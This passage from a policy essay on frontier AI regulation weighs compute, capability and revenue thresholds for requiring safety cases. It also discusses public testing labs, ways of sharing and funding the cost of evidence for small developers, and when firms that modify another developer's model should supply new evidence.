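The gap grows as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Anthropic concedes that the requirement may fall and that a capability threshold may make sense later, and it wants an agency to review the criteria every year.

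Different thresholds can apply to different fields. An American executive order of October 2023, which the next president revoked, set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold would have covered Evo 2, but also harmless models that predict protein shapes.

A capability threshold is closest to what matters, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. Kierans and colleagues list the criteria the Commission may consider, including benchmark results and autonomy, and find it unclear when the Commission would act on them. A small developer that publishes no results may escape attention entirely, and one that suspects its model is above the threshold has a reason to test it badly.

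Revenue and spending are even weaker indicators of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A revenue threshold would not cover such a company, and a spending threshold would cover it only once it spent more than $1 billion in a year. A small team that modifies someone else's published model could stay below both thresholds indefinitely.

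Anthropic's combination of thresholds exempts any developer below the computing threshold, even a rich one, and any developer below both financial thresholds, even if its model is powerful. A law that covered any developer crossing even one threshold would miss fewer dangerous models, but it would also cover large companies that only do ordinary AI work.

A two-stage rule, which would screen every model above a low computing threshold and require a full safety case only for those flagged, might do better. Suppose 50 developers each train one such model and run a standard screening test that costs $100,000. If the test flags five models, and each of those needs a $20 million safety case, the total cost is $105 million. Requiring a full case from all 50 developers would cost $1 billion. The test would have to be reliable, because the law would allow any dangerous model it missed without a full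 safety case, and specialised models would need their own tests. Some small developers would still be unable to afford a safety case if their models were flagged.

### Sharing the cost of evidence

Governments could reduce the cost to small firms of proving safety by testing models themselves. A public laboratory can keep secure computers and expert staff that start-ups could not afford, and it does not depend on developers' fees. Anthropic suggests that a government agency might eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. But a public laboratory may not be able to keep up with demand. If it can test 20 models a year and receives 30, the backlog grows by 10 models, or six months of work, every year, and officials may test the best-known models first. Reserving places for small developers and publishing a deadline for tests would help, but only if the legislature paid for enough staff.

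Developers could also share parts of a safety case. Many need the same list of ways a model might help a terrorist, and the same harmless laboratory problems for testing it. Suppose $12 million of each $20 million case is common to ten developers. If they split that part equally, each pays $1.2 million for it and $8 million for its own tests, or $9.2 million in total. For the firm with $50 million in revenue, the burden drops from 40% of revenue to about 18%, which is still heavy.

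The EU's chemicals regulation requires companies that register the same substance to share some test data and divide the cost. Small firms have complained about what larger ones charge for access. An AI law would need someone to settle such disputes and to make sure that rivals exchanged only safety information, not their prices or plans. Sharing safety arguments can also spread mistakes, because every developer that relies on a common list of dangers may miss one that the list omits.

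Fees that rise with revenue would charge larger firms more. If the covered developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.2% fee would raise $200 million, enough for ten safety cases. The firm with $50 million in revenue would pay $100,000, and the one with $50 billion would pay $100 million. The agency would depend on the largest firms for funding, so the law should fix the rate in advance and keep those firms from deciding how the money is spent.

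Discounts on official fees alone do little to help small firms. In 2025 the FDA charged about $540,000 to review an application for a high-risk medical device, and small businesses paid a quarter of that. The discount saved them about $400,000, but the survey that Rogers cites put the full cost of approval at $75 million. Nearly all the expense is in producing the evidence, so help for small developers has to go toward that work.

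A government could lend a small developer the money to prepare a flagged model's safety case and recover it from later sales. If officials refused to clear the model, the public would lose the money. That loss might be acceptable if the loan kept a promising firm from collapsing during the hold. The programme would need a limit, though, or it would pay for cases with little chance of succeeding.

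### Firms that build on someone else's model

Most small AI companies never train a frontier model. They buy access to one and turn it into a product, such as a legal assistant. If each of them needed its own safety case, a rule aimed at a few laboratories would burden thousands of firms. A sensible rule would let them rely on the original developer's case as long as they stayed within the conditions it described.

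It is hard to decide when a change is large enough to need new evidence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This exempts nearly everyone, but much less retraining can remove a model's safeguards. New software around a model can also give it abilities that the original tests missed, without any retraining.

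A better trigger would be a change that breaks an assumption in the original safety case. For example, if the assumption is that the model cannot run code on outside servers, a customer that gives it this ability would have to supply evidence about the change. The customer could do so only if it knew the assumption, so the developer would have to share a usable summary of its safety case. Otherwise the developer could withhold safety information to stop customers from building competing products.
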